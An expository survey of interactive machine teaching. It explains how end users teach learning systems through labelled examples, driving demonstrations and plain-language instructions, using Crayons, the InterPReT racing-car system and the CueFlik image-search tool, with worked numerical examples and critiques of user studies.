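# How end users teach learning systems by adding, reviewing and withdrawing demonstrations and instructions

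## What a user changes when teaching a learning system

Interactive machine teaching is a way of building a learning system by having the person who will use it teach it. This person, the end user, has no training in building such systems. The user gives the system examples or demonstrates the task, instructs it in ordinary language, reviews what it learned, then adds to the teaching, changes it or withdraws part of it. The teaching set is all the examples, demonstrations and instructions in force at a given moment.

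In the older way of working, users can change the system only through specialists. In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues describe how machine-learning specialists once grouped protein structures for a team of biochemists. The specialists computed a grouping, met the biochemists to hear what was wrong with it, such as two proteins that did not belong together or a cluster that was too small, and adjusted the settings before the next meeting. The specialists found this so laborious that they wrote new algorithms that let people try many groupings in one sitting.

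### The teaching loop

The term "interactive machine learning" entered research on human-computer interaction with *Interactive machine learning* (2003), by Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen of Brigham Young University. Their tool, Crayons, builds classifiers (programs that sort items into classes) for the pixels of a camera image, so that an interface can follow a hand or a laser dot. Fails and Olsen call the procedure a "paint, view, correct" loop in a companion paper, *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*.

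The user loads some pictures into Crayons, names the classes (Skin and Background, say) and paints a few pixels of each. Crayons trains a classifier on the painted pixels and shows its classification of every pixel as a see-through layer over the picture. The user looks for mistakes, paints over some of them with the right class, and asks for a new classifier. A "Nothing" crayon erases a label painted in error. In the hand-tracking example, the first classifier labeled too much of the hand as background, so the user painted more skin. The second classifier found most of the hand but labeled some of the background as skin, and another round of painting corrected this.

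Fails and Olsen wanted each round of training in Crayons to take one to three seconds, so they accepted a less powerful learner. Crayons uses a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests on features such as colour, and it looks for each test's threshold only in the middle fifth of a feature's values. They expected quick corrections by the user to make up for the cruder learner. Five briefly trained users all reached the target of 98% of pixels correct on four problems in under ten minutes. Average times ran from 39 seconds for a laser spot to 5 minutes 20 seconds for skin. However, the 98% was measured against answers the researchers had prepared for a set of training images, so it shows how well the classifier fit the teaching material. They wrote that the classifier's goal was "not to predict the designer's intent into new situations" but to reflect quickly what the user had painted.

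Amershi and colleagues describe the updates in such a loop as rapid, focused and incremental, where "focused" means that only one aspect of the model changes. "Focused" describes the user's input better than the resulting change in output. In the hand example, the user painted skin on the hand, and the labels in the background changed.

Ramos, Meek and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive machine teaching*, gave the person in the loop the larger role of teacher. Song, Ramos and Bodik (2023), in *Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples where and how*, divide that role into planning and updating a curriculum, explaining knowledge about the subject, and reviewing the learner's progress. A Crayons user mostly reviews progress and responds by painting. A teacher also thinks ahead to cases the learner has not seen, and gives reasons as well as answers.

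In *Do Machine Teachers Dream of Algorithms?*, Ramos, Ng and colleagues (2020) gave subject experts office materials to teach with and had people play the part of the learning system. The teachers expressed more than labels, and they judged their learners by more than predictions. Because the learners were human, the study shows what people would like to express, but not whether an algorithm could use it.

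*Human-in-the-loop machine learning*, a survey by Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues (2023), distinguishes machine teaching from related approaches by who controls the learning process. In active learning the system keeps control and picks the items for the person to label, while in machine teaching the human expert has control. Active learning often needs fewer labels, but people do not always enjoy it. Amershi and colleagues cite a study in which a robot's constant questions annoyed its teachers, some of whom reported that they had come to "turn their brain off".

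Users' own judgements can also change. Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, cite an experiment in which people labelled the same websites twice, four weeks apart, and gave the same label only 81% of the time. Users sometimes also learn from the system's errors. Amershi and colleagues report that a professional cellist training a gesture recogniser discovered through its errors that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. A teaching set that was right when the user made it may therefore need revising later.

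Dudley and Kristensson compare the data in these systems to the source code of an ordinary program, because users edit it to change the system's behaviour. They split the work into six activities: choosing features, choosing a type of model, steering the model, assessing its quality, deciding whether to stop, and putting the result into use. They find that most studies cover only steering. Deciding whether to stop has had little attention, and it is hard for novices because training, unlike drawing a machine part, has no natural end point. *Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, a later thesis from Brigham Young University, notes that Crayons gave users no guidance on which pixels to label or when the task was complete.

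### Examples, demonstrations, instructions and rules

A labelled example is an item that the user has marked with the right answer, such as a pixel marked "skin" or a comment marked "abusive". A demonstration is a recording of the user performing the task, containing a sequence of situations and what the user did in each. An instruction is a statement in ordinary language of how the system should behave, such as "slow down before turns". A rule is a stored requirement that the system applies to later cases that meet a condition, such as putting any message from the school into the family folder. The user may write the rule, or the system may derive it from a correction, which is any input the user gives in response to a mistake.

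Each of these leaves out information that the system has to infer. A label gives the answer but not the reason, so a classifier trained on ten labelled pictures of dogs on grass may have learned to detect grass. A driving demonstration records every slip of the thumb along with the intended steering, without marking which is which. "Slow down before turns" gives a reason but no speed or distance. The rule about the school is exact but fails when the teacher writes from a private address. Users also seldom specify the scope of an instruction or correction, meaning the range of later situations they intend it to cover.

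When an interface accepts only one kind of input, people use it to express other kinds too. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which users trained a simulated agent to bake a cake by rewarding or punishing it. Although the researchers had told users that they could not direct the agent's next action, users tried to do so by giving rewards to objects they wanted it to pick up, such as an empty bowl within its reach. The algorithm treated these rewards as feedback on what the agent had already done. After the researchers changed the interface and the algorithm to accept guidance, the agent learned significantly better.

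Pinhanez (2019), in *Machine Teaching by Domain Experts*, drew on this kind of evidence to argue that labelling restricts experts to expressing what they know as inputs and outputs, while human teaching also uses concepts, definitions, procedures and tests. The essay predicted that this restriction would lead to a deep learning winter. The criticism of labelling still holds, but the winter did not come, and deep learning, in the form of language models, made it practical to teach systems through instructions in ordinary language.

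### Learning from demonstrations, and what one mistake does

A policy is the learned mapping from what an agent observes to what it does. Imitation learning chooses, among the policies that the system can represent, the one whose actions lie closest to the demonstrated actions. Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026), in *InterPReT*, whose system learns to drive a simulated racing car, write the standard objective as

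θ̂ = arg min over θ of Σ ‖a − π_θ(s)‖, summed over all pairs (s, a) in D.

D is the set of demonstrations, s is a situation the user faced, and a is what the user did there. π_θ(s) is what the policy would do in the same situation, where θ is its adjustable numbers. Training adjusts θ to minimize the total gap between the policy's actions and the user's. The sum doesn't measure how well the task is done, so a blunder in D counts as much as a perfect turn. It also leaves out situations the user never demonstrated.

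Suppose a policy computes action = w × signal, where w is the only number to learn. The user wants the action to be twice the signal and gives three demonstrations, written as (signal, action): (1, 2), (2, 4) and, by mistake, (3, 0). The system fits w by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the demonstrated actions and the policy's actions. The resulting w is the sum of signal times action divided by the sum of the squared signals, or (2 + 8 + 0) / (1 + 4 + 9) = 10/14, about 0.71 instead of the intended 2.

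| Teaching set | w | Action at signal 2 (the user wants 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 0) | 10/14 = 0.71 | 1.43 |
| the same, plus a good (3, 6) | 28/23 = 1.22 | 2.43 |
| the original three, minus the mistaken (3, 0) | 10/5 = 2 | 4 |
| the original three, minus the good (2, 4) | 2/10 = 0.2 | 0.4 |

The mistaken demonstration at signal 3 spoiled the answer at signal 2, which the user had taught correctly. Adding correct demonstrations dilutes the error slowly, and it takes nineteen copies of (3, 6) to push w past 1.9. Removing the mistaken demonstration cancels the error in one step, but removing the wrong one makes the results worse than removing nothing. A delete button therefore helps little if the user cannot tell which demonstration caused the error.

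How quickly good teaching reduces the effect of bad teaching depends on whether the system adds up squared gaps or plain distances, a choice the user never sees. Squaring gives large gaps extra weight. With plain distances, as in the formula from Zhu and colleagues, a single good example, (3, 6), is enough to bring w to exactly 2.

Withdrawal is also limited by the feedback loop between user and system, because deleting a mistake removes only the mistake and not the demonstrations the user added to compensate for it. Suppose the user notices the weak response and, before finding the mistake, compensates with an exaggerated demonstration, (2, 8). This improves w to 26/18, or 1.44. When the user then finds and deletes (3, 0), w jumps to 26/9, or 2.89, well past the target, because the exaggerated demonstration is still in the teaching set.

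### Where the system keeps the teaching

What adding or removing an item does depends on where the system stores it. There are three main places.

Crayons stores what users teach it in a data set and retrains its classifier from that data. Adding an item adds a term to the sum that training minimises, and removing an item removes its term. Until the system retrains, adding or deleting an item leaves the trained model unchanged. After retraining, any output may change, including outputs that were right before. The need to retrain hardly matters for a model that retrains in three seconds, but it matters a great deal for a large commercial model that its owner will not retrain for one person.

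A person can read what a system has been taught when it is stored as an explicit program or list of rules. A new rule affects only the cases that meet its condition and that no higher-priority rule already decides. If the user deletes the rule, those cases fall back to the remaining rules or defaults. Because each rule has a limited scope, its effect is easy to predict, but ten rules written for ten particular messages may not cover an eleventh.

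A system can also keep a user's teaching as plain text and give it to a language model each time the model runs, without changing the model's learned weights. Additions and deletions take effect at the next use. This makes withdrawing a line simple, but adding one is less predictable because the model may not follow the new line, and the line may change how the model treats older ones. Editing the text doesn't change anything the system has already produced, such as a sent message.

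InterPReT combines both kinds of teaching in a single system. It keeps a list of instructions and a set of demonstrations, and its policy is a program with adjustable weights. When the user adds a demonstration, the system keeps the program and retrains its weights on the larger set. When the user adds an instruction, the system sends the whole list to a language model, which writes a new program, and then fits that program's weights to all the demonstrations. When the user removes a demonstration or an instruction, the system repeats the same steps with those that remain. Adding one instruction can therefore replace the entire program, and removing it may not restore the old one, because a language model may write a different program from the same list.

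### Questions for every case

Four questions apply to any learning system that end users teach: what the user can see, what the user can change, how far a change spreads, and who measured the result on new cases.

Dudley and Kristensson distinguish reviewing single outputs from inspecting the model as a whole, and a user may be able to do one without the other. Better views help people find mistakes. Song and colleagues gave ten people a query language for searching video frames that a model had classified, and gave another ten the same language plus two interactive charts of the model's predictions. The group with the charts found more errors, of more kinds. But the researchers left out retraining to keep the sessions short, so the study does not show that the frames people found would have improved the model.

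That gap is common, which is why the question about new cases matters most. In *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011) note that users rely on their own assessment of a model to work out how to improve it. A user who looks only at the cases already in the teaching set can be pleased with a system that has overfitted, meaning that it fits those cases so closely that it does worse on others. Some tools try to guard against this. PICL, a teaching tool from Microsoft, sets aside part of the user's labelled data as a test and uses it to estimate how the model will do on new items. The estimate is only as good as the user's choice of what to label. Dudley and Kristensson, drawing on the work of Fiebrink and colleagues, warn that such a split may mean little, and that end users may find it especially hard to pick test cases that resemble what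 the system will meet later.

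## Teaching a racing car with editable lists of demonstrations and instructions

The home page of InterPReT, the racing-car system by Zhu and colleagues, lists the user's demonstrations on the left and the instructions on the right. The user can review earlier demonstrations and test drives. The user can also withdraw any demonstration or instruction by moving it into a box of items that training ignores, and restore it by moving it back out. Other buttons let the user train the car, test it from a chosen starting point, and see a description of its driving strategy in English.

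The user sees a picture of the track and drives with a gamepad. The policy instead receives numbers for the car's speed and heading and for the position and direction of the next eight tiles of road. Each tile also has a number that is 1 if the tile belongs to a sharp corner and 0 otherwise. The policy uses these numbers to compute the steering, accelerator and brake 25 times a second.

### What each edit sets off

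Zhu and colleagues describe the agent at any moment as four parts, written ⟨I, D, α, Θ⟩. I is the set of instructions and D is the set of demonstrations. α is the structure of the policy, a short program that determines which quantities the car computes and how they depend on one another. Θ is the program's weights.

The simplest example of a structure holds the car at a constant speed. The program subtracts the current speed from a desired speed, then turns a positive difference into acceleration and a negative one into braking. If the desired speed is 60 and the car is doing 40, the difference is 20 and the accelerator goes to 20% of its range. The structure makes the pedals depend on the difference. The desired speed and the scaling of the pedals are weights, which training sets from the demonstrations.

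The four possible edits work like this, where a prime marks the new version of a part:

- Adding a demonstration d: D′ = D ∪ {d}, then Θ′ = Train(α, D′)
- Removing a demonstration d: D′ = D \ {d}, then Θ′ = Train(α, D′)
- Adding an instruction i: I′ = I ∪ {i}, then α′ = Restructure(I′) and Θ′ = Train(α′, D)
- Removing an instruction i: I′ = I \ {i}, then α′ = Restructure(I′) and Θ′ = Train(α′, D)

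Train uses only the program and the current demonstrations, not the old weights, so under these equations a withdrawn demonstration does not affect the new weights. A user who withdraws a demonstration, retrains, puts it back and retrains again should get nearly the same car, apart from small differences due to random sampling during training.

Restructure sends a language model general directions, a worked example from another task (landing a spacecraft), a description of the car's inputs and controls, and the full list of instructions. It does not send the current program or the demonstrations, so a new instruction about braking may also alter the steering, which the user did not mean to change. This is an inference from the design, since Zhu and colleagues did not measure how much of a program changes when one instruction does.

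Experimenting with instructions is also slower. A request to the language model takes three to seven minutes, and the training that follows takes about three more on an ordinary processor.

### One instruction on its way into code

The language model, GPT-5 mini, works in four steps. It lists the variables that the instructions call for, describes the structure in an English paragraph, plans how each variable depends on the others, and writes the program. In the planning step, it decides whether each dependence is positive or negative and picks starting weights to match.

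One participant in the user study wrote "Brake proportional to speed when a curve with red and white barrier is ahead". The resulting line of code amounts to

brake = w × speed × barrier strength,

where barrier strength is the average of the sharp-corner marks on the tiles ahead. Suppose training sets w to 0.5 and the car is doing 70 out of 100, which the program stores as 0.7. If two of the eight tiles ahead belong to a sharp corner, barrier strength is 0.25 and the brake goes to about 0.09. If all eight do, it goes to 0.35. So the car brakes lightly when a corner first comes into view and harder as the corner fills the view. The participant asked for braking in proportion to speed and got it. The gradual build-up was the language model's addition.

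Another participant wanted the car to slow down at corners and "then drive at the previous speed". The resulting program has one target speed for corners and another for straights, and it brakes only when the car is above the target. A car entering a corner slowly would brake under the first participant's program but not necessarily under the second's. Zhu (2026) points out in *Structured Policies for Efficient Knowledge-Guided Learning from Humans*, a master's thesis on the same system, that these programs keep no memory from one moment to the next. After a corner, the car therefore returns to the fixed target for straights, not literally to its previous speed.

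Three more participants asked for the car to stay on the road, each in different words, such as "never leave the road". Zhu and colleagues show that all three programs contain nearly the same variable, and they take this as evidence that the system handles varied phrasing. Each program calculates the variable by subtracting half the track's width from the car's distance to the centre line and replacing negative results with zero. If the program uses the track's true width, the variable stays at zero until the car has crossed the edge.

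If every demonstration stays on the road, the variable is zero at every recorded moment, so its weight doesn't affect the gap that training minimises and stays at the language model's initial estimate. More clean laps wouldn't change the weight. To teach the car how to get back from the grass, the user would have to drive off the road on purpose and record the return.

The starting values of the other weights affect the car's performance too. Zhu's thesis includes an earlier version of the method, in which an expert described the strategy once, in detail. The car scored 922 on the simulator's points scale with the language model's starting values and 824 with random ones. Replacing the language model's program with one written by a researcher made almost no difference. So the finished car's behavior depends partly on numbers that the user neither wrote nor demonstrated, and each rewrite brings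 a new set.

### Users borrow the system's words

Users can call up a description of the car's strategy, which is the English paragraph from the language model's second step. One participant read that the car's desired speed was "low (25) when a sharp corner (border=1) is close" and high, at 85, elsewhere. The participant then wrote an instruction to accelerate to maximum speed if the road was straight or if "the corner is not sharp (border<0.4)". In the next program, the target speed is the maximum whenever the largest border value ahead is below 0.4. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a common language that lets users directly control the structure without coding experience.

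The control existed, but the participant seems to have misunderstood the word "Border". A threshold of 0.4 makes sense for a scale of sharpness, but Border marks sharp corners and is only ever 0 or 1, so any threshold between those values would have had the same effect. A simulator setting that the user could not change determined which corners counted as sharp.

Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) had earlier tried a stricter version of the idea for spreadsheets in *What It Wants Me To Say*. Their system used a language model to turn a user's request into code, then translated the code back into numbered, plain-language steps that the user could edit and resubmit. One participant asked how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won. The steps showed that the program was selecting rows by host city, so the participant changed the column to the winner. Some participants also began to phrase new requests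 the way the system phrased its steps. A comparison with 24 people found no significant difference in time or number of attempts between this system and a version that gave only general advice on phrasing, but interviews and recordings suggested that the editable steps gave participants a better grasp of what the system could do.

Liu and colleagues derived their steps from the finished code, so the steps could expose a mistake in it. InterPReT's language model instead writes the strategy description before the code and before any training. The description covers the structure and some constants, but not the weights learned in training. Adding or withdrawing a demonstration does not change the structure, so the description stays the same. Someone who withdraws a terrible lap will find the same description as before, and has to test the car to see any effect.

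A fluent description may also make users too confident. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016), five people who had taught a robot the Hokey Pokey said its spoken feedback after each move made them believe it understood well, until it made mistakes. InterPReT's users can respond to the description only by writing another instruction. They cannot edit it directly, whereas users of some email sorters can correct the stated reasons for a decision.

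### The driving study

Zhu and colleagues recruited 39 people. Four did not finish, and the researchers excluded one whose car averaged a speed of 7.3, slower than a car that only steers left. The remaining 34 were aged 18 to 44, and 29 of them reported little or no experience of developing AI. Seventeen taught with InterPReT, while the other seventeen used only demonstrations to teach a standard neural network with nearly 4,900 weights and no readable structure. Both groups could review demonstrations and set them aside.

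Participants first practised with the gamepad for about four minutes on average, then taught the car on a single track, with no limit on the number of demonstrations or training rounds. Speed is the number of road tiles covered divided by the time taken, with a limit of 40 seconds. A full track counts as 1,000 tiles, so a speed of 50 means a lap in 20 seconds.

The InterPReT cars averaged 51.5 on the practised track from an ordinary start, and the others averaged 49.6. Zhu and colleagues then tested each submitted car in conditions its teacher might not have tried: ten other tracks, 46 awkward starting positions on the practised track, and random disturbance of the controls.

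| Test | Advantage of InterPReT in average speed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Practised track, ordinary start | 1.9 | −6.3 to 10.1 |
| Unseen tracks | 8.1 | 1.8 to 14.4 |
| Practised track, awkward starts | 8.5 | 0.9 to 16.0 |
| Practised track, disturbed controls | 11.0 | 1.6 to 20.4 |

The first interval follows from the published averages and spreads. The other three are from Zhu and colleagues, and those advantages remained significant after correction for multiple tests. They are substantial compared with typical speeds of about 50, but the intervals are wide, and some of the true advantages could be close to zero.

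Zhu and colleagues call the two groups equivalent on the practised track because a statistical test ruled out a difference of 9 or more in either direction. That margin is wide enough to include the advantages of 8.1 and 8.5 in the other conditions. The study therefore gives good evidence that InterPReT helps in unfamiliar conditions, but weaker evidence that it makes no difference in familiar ones.

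The neural network copied its teachers much more closely than InterPReT did, with a mean squared error on the demonstrations of about 0.001, compared with 0.02 for InterPReT. It still drove worse on new tracks, which is a sign of overfitting.

The InterPReT group also needed less demonstration data, an average of 5,455 against 9,699. Zhu and colleagues call these figures numbers of demonstrations, but they almost certainly count recorded moments, each pairing a situation with the user's action, because the training procedure samples these moments. The figures can't be laps. At a speed of 42, which participants had to reach to pass a practice lap, a lap takes about 24 seconds, so 5,455 laps would take 36 hours. At 25 moments a second, the averages come to about three and a half minutes of driving (roughly nine laps) against six and a half minutes (roughly sixteen laps).

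The saving is 44% of the data, but that amounts to less than three minutes of driving. Sessions with InterPReT lasted longer, at 35.9 minutes against 28.5. The difference was not statistically significant, though with only 17 people per group the study could easily have missed a real one. The wait for a single rewrite is long enough to account for much of the gap. InterPReT's advantage is therefore better driving in new conditions rather than faster teaching.

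Scores on a standard usability questionnaire were practically identical, at 27.8 in both groups. These are probably raw sums on a shorter scale than the questionnaire's usual 0 to 100, on which 27.8 would be very poor. The scores can therefore be used to compare the two systems, but they don't show whether either was pleasant to use.

By chance, four people in the comparison group played video games at least every other day, while nobody in the InterPReT group did. If gaming skill helps people demonstrate, this imbalance put InterPReT at a disadvantage.

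### Which part of the system helped

The two groups differed in several ways. InterPReT's users could write instructions and read a strategy description, and their cars ran on a small program with sensible starting values instead of a large network with random ones. To separate the effects of some of these differences, Zhu and colleagues ran two ablations, which are tests of the system with one component removed. Both reused the teaching material from the InterPReT group.

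In one ablation, the language model wrote a program without the users' instructions, and training then fitted the program to their demonstrations. In the other, the language model used the instructions only to compute useful quantities, such as the distance to the next corner, and fed these into an ordinary neural network. The full system beat both versions in every condition, so the instructions and the program both contributed to its performance.

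The participants had chosen each new demonstration and instruction after watching an InterPReT car drive, so the reused material addressed that car's mistakes. The cars in the ablations would have made different mistakes, and the gap might well have been smaller if live teachers had been able to respond to them.

Neither the main comparison nor the ablations isolate the value of review or withdrawal. Both groups had the box for unused demonstrations, and Zhu and colleagues do not report how often anyone used it. They report that, among InterPReT users, speed on the practised track rose by 1.2 with each training round (95% interval 0.4 to 2.0). A round could follow a new demonstration, a new instruction, a withdrawal or a mixture of these, so the figure shows that driving improved as teaching continued, but not which kind of edit caused the improvement. They do not give the same figure for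 the comparison group, whose cars may have improved just as steadily.

### When users decided to stop

InterPReT lets users decide when to stop teaching. Participants had to test their car at least four times, then could submit it at any time. They could test it only on the track they had practised on, and a bonus of up to $5 depended on its speed on that track.

Both groups stopped at a speed of about 50, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as a sign that they had similar stopping criteria. If they are right, the speeds on the practised track partly measure how fast a car people will accept. A better system would then let users finish with less driving, but wouldn't produce a faster car on that track. The InterPReT group did record less driving.

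The participants also predicted how well their cars would do. For the practised track, InterPReT users gave higher ratings than the comparison group, averaging 5.4 against 4.3. For unseen tracks the averages were 4.5 and 3.9, a difference that could easily be chance. The ratings therefore differed clearly only on the practised track, where the two groups' speeds were about the same, and not on the unseen tracks, where InterPReT was ahead. Users had no way to discover that advantage before they submitted, but a button for a test drive on an unfamiliar track would have let them check.

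People also have more than one reason to stop teaching. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots, one cleaning a room and the other pushing a box of medicine across a table. The videos showed the robots at early, middle and late stages of learning, and people were asked each time how they would help. Some stepped back because they thought the robot had mastered the task ("I think the robot has it all"), which the paper calls satisfied supervision. Others left the robot to explore because they expected it to know the task by now or because they had run out of ideas ("I have reached the end of my wisdom").

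The robots in the videos could not respond to any of this advice, so the study records what people say they would do. It still suggests a problem for systems like InterPReT, where users press submit whether they are satisfied or have given up. Those who have given up might benefit from a hint about which demonstration to review.

### What the two lists cannot express

Instructions in InterPReT help the system interpret demonstrations, but users cannot use them to get more than the demonstrations contain. In Zhu's example, if a user says "go fast" while driving slowly, the car will treat that slow speed as fast. An instruction such as "go faster than my demonstrations" has no effect of its own.

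Even an explicit target speed doesn't make the car faster than the user's demonstrations if training can adjust how strongly the car responds to it. Suppose the program sets the accelerator to k × (target − speed), and an instruction has fixed the target at the maximum, 1. If the user cruises at 0.6 with the accelerator at 0.2, training sets k to 0.5, because 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2, and the car also cruises at 0.6. A learned car can still beat its teacher slightly by driving more evenly. In the expert version from Zhu's thesis, the car scored 922 and the expert's own laps scored 913.

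Every recorded moment in the demonstrations counts equally, so a slow lap has more influence than a fast one. Each training run draws 800 batches of 512 moments from all the demonstrations in use. A lap at a speed of 25 lasts 40 seconds and supplies 1,000 moments, while a lap at 50 supplies only 500. If a user records two hesitant laps and then a good one at double the speed, the good lap makes up only a fifth of the teaching set. Large blunders have even more influence because Zhu and colleagues trained with squared distances rather than the plain distances in their formula.

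Users can withdraw only whole recordings. Unlike a recording of clicks on a computer screen, a steering trace does not divide into separate steps, so a user who takes nine corners well and one badly must keep or withdraw all ten. Some participants could not reliably finish a lap and recorded short stretches of track instead, which would also have made their withdrawals more precise. Users also cannot mark a recording as an example of cornering only. Zhu suggests linking a demonstration to one part of the program so that training adjusts only that part.

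Finding the demonstration to withdraw is harder. The car's test drives involve no chance, so a user can set one demonstration aside, retrain, and compare the driving from the same starting point. But each comparison takes about three minutes of training. Testing ten demonstrations this way would take half an hour, nearly as long as the average session.

Sometimes poor driving can't be traced to a bad demonstration. In pilot tests, the policy also received the rate at which the car was turning. The language model linked this rate to the steering through a weight that was supposed to be negative, so that the car would steer against its own wobble. But in the demonstrations, people going through a bend steered in the direction the car was already turning, so training made the weight positive and the car wobbled more. The demonstrations were sound and the link was sensible, so withdrawing any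 single lap would not have cured the wobble. Zhu concludes that the teacher must watch the learning process closely and reason about the root cause of poor driving. In the main study, the researchers wrote into the request to the language model that the car's readings other than speed and heading were unimportant, and users could not change this through the interface.

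## Choosing, reviewing and removing example pictures

A picture is a much smaller example than a lap of a racing track, so a user can look over dozens at once and mark or unmark one in a second. CueFlik, an image-search tool that researchers at the University of Washington and Microsoft presented in 2008, let people teach it this way. The same group ran three experiments on what CueFlik's users should see and be able to undo.

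Fogarty, Tan and colleagues (2008) built CueFlik to help people search for images by qualities that keywords describe badly. A search for "stereo", for example, returns product photos mixed with other pictures associated with the word. Someone who wants only product photos marks a few as matches and some other pictures as non-matches. CueFlik then reorders the thousand or so results, and the user adds examples until the order looks right. The user can save the learned concept and apply it to other searches, such as "phone" or "car". CueFlik predates image models that accept a written description, which would be the obvious thing to try today.

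### How a few examples reorder a thousand pictures

CueFlik measures how far apart two pictures are in hue, saturation, brightness, edges, overall shape and texture. The total distance D between pictures i and j is a weighted sum of these measures:

D(i, j) = w₁d₁(i, j) + w₂d₂(i, j) + …

CueFlik learns the weights from the user's examples. It chooses the weights that minimise

Σ D(i, j) over pairs of matches + Σ D(i, j) over pairs of non-matches + ln Σ e^(−D(i, j)) over all pairs.

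The first two sums are small when examples with the same label lie close together. The last term is small when the examples lie far apart, which stops all the weights from shrinking to zero. If the matches are yellow and have nothing else in common, hue gets a large weight and the other measures get small ones. Each picture in the results then receives a score,

score = 1 − d_P / (d_P + d_N),

where d_P is its distance to the nearest match and d_N its distance to the nearest non-match. A score near 1 puts the picture at the top.

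Suppose a user has marked a yellow taxi as a match and a blue bicycle as a non-match, and that hue and shape each have a weight of 0.5. A red taxi differs from the yellow one by 0.8 in hue and 0.1 in shape, and from the bicycle by 0.6 in hue and 0.5 in shape. Its weighted distances are 0.45 from the yellow taxi and 0.55 from the bicycle, so it scores 0.55. The user now marks a lemon as a match. The lemon shares the yellow taxi's colour but not its shape, so the weights shift, say to 0.9 for hue and 0.1 for shape. The red taxi's distances become 0.73 and 0.59, and its score falls to 0.45, which puts it in the rejected half even though the lemon looks nothing like it.

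So an example raises the pictures near it in the ranking and also changes the weights for all the others. The change in weights confused some participants, who had built a good visual concept and then tried to narrow it by subject, using new examples that shared the subject but looked different. They expected the visual side of the concept to stay fixed, but the weights changed and the ranking shifted in ways they could not predict.

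Removing an example from CueFlik restores the ranking from before it was added, because the minimisation that sets the weights has a single solution and the same examples therefore always give the same weights. The exception is before the user marks a first non-match, when CueFlik uses randomly drawn pictures in place of non-matches. InterPReT cannot guarantee that withdrawing an instruction will restore its earlier behaviour.

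### Showing less of the ranking

Fogarty and colleagues asked 12 people to teach CueFlik concepts such as "clipart" and "quiet scenery", allowing two and a half minutes per concept. Participants worked from a printed sheet of ten target pictures. CueFlik left those ten out of the results on screen, and the researchers measured how far each finished concept raised them in the ranking.

One version of the editor showed the whole ranking, while another showed only the top 50 and bottom 50 pictures. With the shorter view, people built better concepts (p ≈ 0.04), used fewer examples (p ≈ 0.01) and took less time (p ≈ 0.02). The difference in quality only just meets the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. People with the shorter view also left the editor more often, perhaps to check the full ranking.

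Fogarty and colleagues suggest that seeing more pictures can lead to a worse concept because users start labelling pictures in the middle of the ranking, where CueFlik is least certain. Users can always find small mistakes there, and each one tempts them to add another label. These pictures are hard to rank, so labelling many of them may teach CueFlik weights that reflect irrelevant details.

The experiment supports the first half of this explanation better than the second. People who saw the full ranking labeled more and took longer. But the researchers also tried adding a few of the most uncertain pictures to the display, as active learning recommends, and found no significant effect on quality. If such pictures spoiled a concept by themselves, the experiment might have shown some harm, though with 12 people it could easily have missed a modest effect.

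The concepts carried over to new searches. When participants kept a concept through three related searches, they gave 17.4 examples on average, compared with 24.2 when they started over each time. Quality did not differ significantly.

### Better examples, but no better sense of when to stop

The best matches teach the system little because they closely resemble pictures the user has already marked. *Overview-Based Example Selection in End-User Interactive Concept Learning* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2009) therefore tested displays with more variety. Twenty people used five versions of the editor, each with 84 pictures on screen. One version showed the most certain matches and non-matches, and the other four showed overviews of all the pictures CueFlik currently accepted or rejected. To build the simplest overview, CueFlik adds one picture at a time, choosing each to be unlike those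 already chosen and typical of those remaining.

The researchers recorded the average position of the hidden targets throughout each task to find when each concept was at its best, which was when the average was lowest.

| | Surest matches | Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Targets' average position at the best moment | 149 | 128 |
| Time to reach that moment | 120 s | 108 s |
| Further time spent teaching | 56 s | 89 s |
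| Further labelling actions | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Targets' average position at the end | 223 | 178 |

Users trained better concepts with overviews, both at the concepts' best point and at the end. They did not label a significantly different number of pictures, so the gain came from labelling more useful ones. Two of the overviews placed near-identical pictures together so that users could label a whole group at once, and these did worse than the two without groups (197 against 159 at the end). One participant complained that "too many were duplicated".

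People who used overviews spent 45% of their time teaching after the concept had peaked. Stopping at the right moment would have helped more than having better pictures to label, since someone who did so with the older display would have finished at 149, much better than the 178 that overview users actually reached.

That comparison slightly overstates the benefit of stopping at the best moment. No real user could have recovered the whole loss, because the researchers identified that moment afterwards. The score also rises and falls, so its highest value will usually beat its last one.

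An overview's variety makes it good for teaching but bad for judging progress. Someone who sees only the surest matches can decide that the concept works and stop. An overview also shows weaker matches, so there is nearly always another picture to correct. Participants could not see the targets either, so they had no independent way to tell that their last few labels had made the concept worse. Some noticed anyway: "as I kept going it did worse".

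### Undo works better than a progress graph

Those participants had no easy way back to the better concept. In *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2010) gave users a history of their recent models, with each model's top pictures and a graph of its estimated reliability. Users could undo and redo steps, remove individual examples, or click on an earlier model to return to it.

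*Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2011) reports that people used revision in 68% of the tasks that offered it and finished with better models in the same amount of time. The 2010 paper reports this improvement only for difficult concepts. One participant compared working without revision to "typing on a keyboard without a backspace key".

To return to an earlier model, a user only needs to notice that its results were better, without finding the example that made later results worse. Going back also removes any good examples added since then. The published results do not separate the effects of the different methods of revision, so they do not show which helped most.

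The history was less helpful, as it led people to spend more time and take more actions without improving quality. They treated the graph as a score to raise, and one admitted to wanting "the graph to go up" instead of concentrating on the results.

Users could easily raise the graph of estimated reliability without improving the ranking much. CueFlik calculated the estimate by leaving out each example in turn and checking whether the others classified it correctly. Suppose a user has ten examples and CueFlik classifies seven correctly, so the estimate is 70%. The user then adds ten near-copies of an easy match. Whenever one copy is left out, the other copies remain in the teaching set, so CueFlik classifies all ten correctly. The estimate rises to 17 out of 20, or 85%.

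Even with revision, the final models were somewhat worse than the best earlier ones. Undo helps users who have noticed a decline, but it doesn't alert them to one.

### What people leave out of their own photographs

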